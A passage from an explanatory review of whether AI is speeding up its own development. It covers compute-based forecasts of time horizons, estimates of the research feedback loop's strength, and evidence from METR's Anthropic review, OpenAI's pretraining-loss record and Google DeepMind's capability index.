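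Horizons and computing power grew together, so the trend may continue only if companies keep buying chips at the same rate. Whitfill and colleagues turned this idea into a forecast. They assumed that horizons depend on effective compute, and that the pace of algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute and on how hard ideas have become to find. With both kinds of compute growing at the same rate, the result is

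$$g_h = 0.45 \times (1 + r) \times g_C$$

where $g_h$ and $g_C$ are the growth rates of the horizon and of compute, *r* is the returns to research, and 0.45 is the exponent they measured for training compute.

In this model, a little over half of the growth in horizons came directly from larger training runs and the rest from better algorithms. But progress in algorithms is itself driven by the compute used for experiments, so the whole trend depends on compute. If compute grew half as fast, horizons would take 14 months to double instead of seven. Adding human researchers to the model changes this only slightly.

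Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They project a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029, and a one-month horizon at 80 percent reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies. Longer horizons are delayed more because more of the growth they need comes after the slowdown. The delays would be even longer if extra compute is becoming less effective, and the largest models they tested show some sign of this.

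The strict link between horizons and compute has not held up well since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, calculates that horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024, without a matching acceleration in compute. It attributes the faster growth mainly to reinforcement learning, which brought large gains while it still used a small share of compute. It predicts that growth will return to its earlier pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's review of Anthropic found no such slowdown by October 2026.

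### How the 2025 forecasts turned out

The seven-month doubling trend was too slow. Starting from o3, which scored 121 minutes on the revised test, it implies a horizon of about five and a half hours by February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, which corresponds to a doubling roughly every 115 days. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures*, written by the scenario's co-author, had already reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's newest models were on the project's faster curve.

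*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred by most measures, though the gap has narrowed. The project's own review in February 2026 put progress at about two-thirds of the predicted pace, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), and its August review put it at 70 to 90 percent. These averages combine very different quantities. A critic quoted by Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's contribution to research speed was only 17 percent of the predicted level, while the revenue of leading AI companies was at 80 percent and later exceeded the forecast.

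In November, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI's contribution to research speed was five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large reversal within a year suggests that this contribution, which matters most for an intelligence explosion, is very hard to measure.

Most other forecasters were too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with the results. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

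These results favour extending recent trends over expecting them to stop. They don't test whether doublings keep getting shorter, because METR's measurements ended before the two kinds of curve had clearly separated.

### What trends predict in the test case

A trend line does not account for the number of chips or researchers. Taken literally, it predicts that horizons will keep doubling at the same rate after the stock of chips stops growing and AI takes over all research. There is little reason to believe this, because chips and research staff both grew throughout the period the trend is based on.

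The model from Whitfill and colleagues predicts a sharp slowdown if compute is fixed, because training runs stop growing and algorithms improve ever more slowly. If *r* is 0.95, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI, and research effort is proportional to compute, the next doubling of the horizon takes about three years and the one after that about fifteen. But the model assumes that extra researchers, human or artificial, have no effect on progress, which rules out a software intelligence explosion.

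If AI researchers instead improved algorithms ten times as fast as before, time horizons would at first double about every six weeks, even without new chips. This assumes that horizons respond to effective compute as Whitfill and colleagues estimate.

If each doubling of the time horizon needs a smaller gain in effective compute than the last, horizons could accelerate even while software progress slows. They could then become infinite while algorithms are still improving at an ordinary pace. An AI with an infinite horizon could still be poor at choosing projects, so an infinite horizon would not by itself cause an intelligence explosion.

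## How strong the feedback loop is now

Time horizons do not measure how much of AI's progress comes from AI itself. Researchers can estimate that by measuring each part of the feedback loop and multiplying the results, or by looking inside an AI company for signs that its progress has sped up. So far, most of the calculations put the loop below the strength it needs to sustain itself, but the most detailed look inside a company found progress at about twice its earlier pace.

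### A threshold of 15 percent

Cunningham and colleagues reduce the loop to three factors. Progress keeps accelerating without growth in outside inputs if their product is above 1:

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first factor is the returns to research, *r*. The second is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes one percent more capable. The third is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become one percent more efficient. Research effort combines human staff, experiment compute and AI researchers in a single quantity. This is a big simplification, but it lets Cunningham and colleagues use data from past research, done mostly by humans, to predict what AI research would achieve.

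One estimate of *r* comes from dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort both grew about threefold a year, so this estimate is about 1.

The third factor comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Cunningham and colleagues define capability as *e* raised to the index score, so each extra point is the same percentage gain. In Epoch AI's data, the score rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute rises by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, which makes the third factor 6.5.

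The second factor then has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With an *r* of 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research as the last, so those 4.5 points have to double research output to keep the pace steady. That is about 15 percent per point, compounded continuously. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

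The arbitrary scale of the index does not affect this test. If Epoch AI had doubled every model's score, a doubling of efficiency would bring twice as many points, so each point would need to add only half as much research output.

### What the last 16 points were worth

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each point has actually added to engineers' productivity. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent Claude Code, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point (ln 4 divided by 16).

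The product of the three factors is then about 0.56. If it stayed constant in the test case, each doubling of efficiency would raise research output by 48 percent, but the next doubling would need twice as much research, so each doubling would take about a third longer than the one before.

Even 9 percent may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Labour is also only one input to research. If it has a weight of a third, as in Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed compute, quadrupling labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per point.

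However, 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The average is consistent with a gain per point that rose in a straight line from zero at Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 17 percent at Opus 4.8, which is above the threshold.

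Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, is more pessimistic and estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam uses the same model. The difference is about as large as the disagreement over how much AI helps researchers:

| Rise in research output over the 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop | Time for each doubling of efficiency, compared with the last |
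|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (Anthropic engineers' estimate) | 9% | 0.56 | 1.35 times |
| 2-fold (top of a METR survey) | 4% | 0.28 | 1.65 times |
| 1.6-fold (4-fold gain, but only in labour) | 3% | 0.19 | 1.76 times |
| 1.4-fold (bottom of the METR survey) | 2% | 0.14 | 1.82 times |

A loop that is five to ten times too weak has a strength between 0.1 and 0.2, as in the last two rows. With the other two factors unchanged, AI would have raised research output by only 28 to 64 percent over those 16 points.

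### How firm is the threshold?

The threshold itself depends on how fast algorithms improve, which the published estimates disagree about. The table keeps the growth of research effort at threefold a year and changes only the growth of algorithmic efficiency, *A*:

| Growth in *A* per year | Gain needed per point | Gain needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 42% | 790-fold |
| 2.1-fold | 23% | 38-fold |
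| 3-fold | 15% | 12-fold |
| 6-fold | 9% | 4.5-fold |
| 10-fold | 7% | 3.2-fold |

The engineers' fourfold gain would already be enough if Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year is right, but no plausible gain would be enough at the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for small training runs.

Research effort may also be growing much faster than threefold now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it started below 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues leave out this growth because they don't know what share of research spending goes to each input. Including it would raise their estimate of how fast research effort grew and lower *r*, unless algorithmic progress had sped up just as much.

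The figure of 6.5 may be too high. Newer models usually have both more compute and better algorithms, so some of the gains attributed to compute in comparisons across models may have come from the algorithms. A slope of 4 instead of 6.5 would raise the threshold to 25 percent. And if some algorithms work well only in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, a gain in algorithmic efficiency is worth less than the same gain in compute when chips are fixed.

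Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the second factor without asking engineers. Some earlier studies imply that one more point on the index has the same effect as having 16 to 35 percent more AI researchers. Total research effort rises by less than that, because only a share of the research budget pays for running AI researchers. That share would have to be just over half to reach the threshold at the top of the range, and even 100 percent would fall slightly short at the bottom.

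In the test case, AI researchers would do all the labour, but experiments would still need compute. If labour's share of the budget were a third, the loop's strength would be between 0.33 and 0.65. The calculation holds the compute for running AI researchers fixed and leaves out efficiency gains that would let the same chips run more of them. It also relies on a 2023 study of much weaker models, so it is no more reliable than the engineers' estimate.

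### Asking people how much AI helps them

Most of the evidence on the second factor comes from people's own estimates. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about the value of their work with and without AI tools around March 2026. It asked this in three ways, and also asked for estimates for March 2025 and March 2027. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the answers implied that AI made people 1.4 to 2 times as productive, at most half of what Anthropic's engineers reported.

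The difference may be real, since Anthropic's staff use better models and know them well. But METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that it gave little evidence about the overall risk. METR's own research has also found that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

Experiments would be better, but they have become harder to run. In 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on individual tasks and found that experienced open-source developers were slower with them. When METR (2026) tried to update the result, many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The study therefore probably missed the people who benefit most from AI, which would make the measured speed-up too small. METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which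 changed who took part, and it could not reliably measure how long developers spent on tasks when they ran several agents at once. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but cannot say by how much.

Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster once models could work alone for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it is based on lines of code and not their quality.

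Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, the figure still implies, under all the standard economic models, that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. In one simple model, coding accounts for a third of research output, so eight times as much code multiplies output by the cube root of eight, which is two. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion, and the assumption about quality is doubtful because AI-written code tends to be long.

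The newest self-reports are much higher. Anthropic staff reported a 12-fold gain in October 2026, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. Taken literally, that doubling would meet the 15 percent threshold if fewer than 4.5 index points separated the two models. If labour has a weight of a third, the gap would have to be under 1.5 points.

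Tests of AI's research ability don't rely on self-reports, but their results are hard to convert into a productivity gain. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at research decisions 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. AI also tends to beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but it has low pass rates on complex debugging. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that many of the ideas from July's agents in the NanoGPT speedrun were not very original, though newer models have done much better at choosing experiments.

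### Inside Anthropic

METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November, after a review that lasted from 12 August to 29 October. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, past records of algorithmic efficiency, figures for training compute and spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 staff members.

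Anthropic's own version of the ECI gives a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

According to Infobae, METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If AI supplied 80 percent of the extra speed, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Staff told METR that AI mostly helps human researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

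METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, so everything else must have sped up by more than the index did. Suppose the index rises in step with the logarithm of training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, where efficiency includes better data and reinforcement learning as well as better use of chips. Suppose also that in the earlier period compute grew fourfold a year and efficiency threefold. For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast with the same growth in compute, efficiency would have to grow about 28-fold a year, which is three times the old pace on a logarithmic scale.

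Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic could redact anything from METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could only disclose that the redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them, so readers have to rely on its judgement. In a statement that Chan and Huamani reproduce, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

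The redactions don't necessarily mean that Anthropic was hiding a weaker result. METR found that a public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR takes no payment for its reviews, though AI companies give it access to their models.

The speed-up is also harder to see in public data. Anthropic had estimated it at 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these finished training between July and October. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at released models could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no lasting change in the rate. The case for a lasting change therefore depends on a few recent models.

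Another possible cause is the switch to reasoning models. Epoch AI found that these models brought a one-off jump in scores and have since improved about two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, before the first reasoning model appeared, so it includes months of slower progress. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, but it thinks AI research assistance accounts for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The data that might confirm this are redacted.

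According to thezvi, the result surprised METR's own team, which had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### OpenAI's loss record and Google DeepMind's steady index

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the first long public record of pre-training progress at a leading company. It reports log-perplexity, another name for the loss, on OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The newest models score below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began to solve major open problems in mathematics. A model at 0.99 typically gives the right token a probability of 37 percent, and a model at 0.76 gives it 47 percent.

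METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates from this record that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further reduction takes a larger multiple of compute. For example, if Kaplan's law held for this code, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 with unchanged methods would take about 37 times the compute.

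The factor of seven is large partly because progress in the earlier period was slow. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved in those years mostly through reinforcement learning and other post-training, which pre-training loss does not measure, so a company's models can improve quickly while that loss hardly changes.

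The data may also contain errors. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits it had little held-out text to test on. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published scores may not correct for that. Microsoft has since reported a score of 0.819 for one of its models, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Both scores use the same test data and tokens, which makes them easier to compare, but a flaw in the test data would affect both.

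OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. If the acceleration is real, this explanation fits the theory that progress depends on growing research effort and chips better than the theory of a self-sustaining loop.

Pachocki thinks this could change suddenly, as it did in mathematics, where one better model began to solve problem after problem. He considers a similarly rapid series of basic advances in pre-training conceivable as soon as 2027. He notes that simple insights in the field have gone unnoticed for years, but also that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. Testing a new training method requires chips, whereas a mathematician or a computer can check a proof without running an experiment.

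Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate, though one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

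A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. The October finding is better evidence about the period it covers, because it rests on a measured trend and his remark came in an interview. The two may also be compatible, because if ideas get harder to find, AI assistance can be a large part of what keeps progress steady without making it faster.

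Anthropic's and DeepMind's results may differ partly because their researchers use AI agents to different extents, or because the companies use different indexes. Naam relies mainly on data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that the loop is weak, and points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic has not released similarly detailed data.

### Why a doubled pace may not last

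Anthropic has clearly sped up, but it was still adding chips and human staff throughout METR's review, so the speed-up doesn't show whether progress would keep accelerating without those additions.

Suppose that chips and staff had stopped growing in October 2026, when software was improving about three times as fast as before. What happens next depends on the strength of the loop. The table gives the pace of software progress as a multiple of the old rate, which was threefold a year:

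| Strength of the loop | At the start | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (Naam's upper figure) | 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.56 (Anthropic engineers' estimate) | 3 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 3 | 4.5 | 8.8 | infinite after 18 months |

All four rows start from the same speed-up, so the speed-up alone cannot distinguish them. In the first two, most of the gain disappears within a year because research gets harder faster than better AI can compensate. The table assumes an *r* of 1, a constant feedback loop and no limit on how many researchers can work in parallel, so the exact numbers matter less than the direction.

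In practice, the strength of the loop would change over time. If each new model added more to research than the last, a loop at 0.56 could strengthen until it passed 1, even with a fixed supply of chips. If AI ran out of the tasks it is good at, a loop at 1.2 could weaken, and progress would slow again.

A better test would be whether the gain in research output per index point rises from one model to the next. METR had relevant data, including the companies' spending on agents and staff reports by team, but Anthropic did not allow it to publish the details. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish their growth in algorithmic efficiency, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI agents, and the share of technical advances that comes from AI.

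So far, the evidence counts against particular theories more clearly than it supports an explosion. The speed-up at Anthropic came without faster growth in training compute, so scaling laws alone cannot explain it. Extrapolating a fixed trend did not predict it either. The speed-up fits the effective-compute theory, with better software substituting for extra chips. It also fits the economic loop if much of the extra research labour came from running agents on more chips.

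Bottleneck theories can explain why Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than appear in its models. But METR saw no strong diminishing returns in the data it reviewed. If that assessment is right, bottlenecks are slowing the loop but have not yet stopped it from strengthening.

The data theory and the idea of narrow acceleration both predict that progress will speed up first on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic's index mostly covers such tasks, so METR's result fits this prediction but gives little information about management, medicine or scientific judgement. Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model also fits the evidence so far, because frequent releases can make a series of short bursts look like a steady acceleration.

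### What researchers expect

The speed of recent change has surprised forecasters. In a pilot study that METR ran in August 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance, and superforecasters 8 percent, that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. About 14 months later, Anthropic's index was already rising 1.9 times as fast, and a threefold speed-up was only just outside the estimate's interval. The comparison is rough because the forecast covered the field and METR reviewed a single company, but the experts' 20 percent now looks low.

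Researchers also disagree about how much full automation would speed up progress. The range from Davidson and Houlden's survey runs from 2-fold, little more than Anthropic's present speed-up, to 20-fold, or two decades of progress in a year. The speed-up could still fade, whatever its size.

Forecasts of when AI research will be automated vary as much. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa described a simple model in METR's *Notes* that put 99 percent automation at around 2032. In May, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. After METR's review, Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data had Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.
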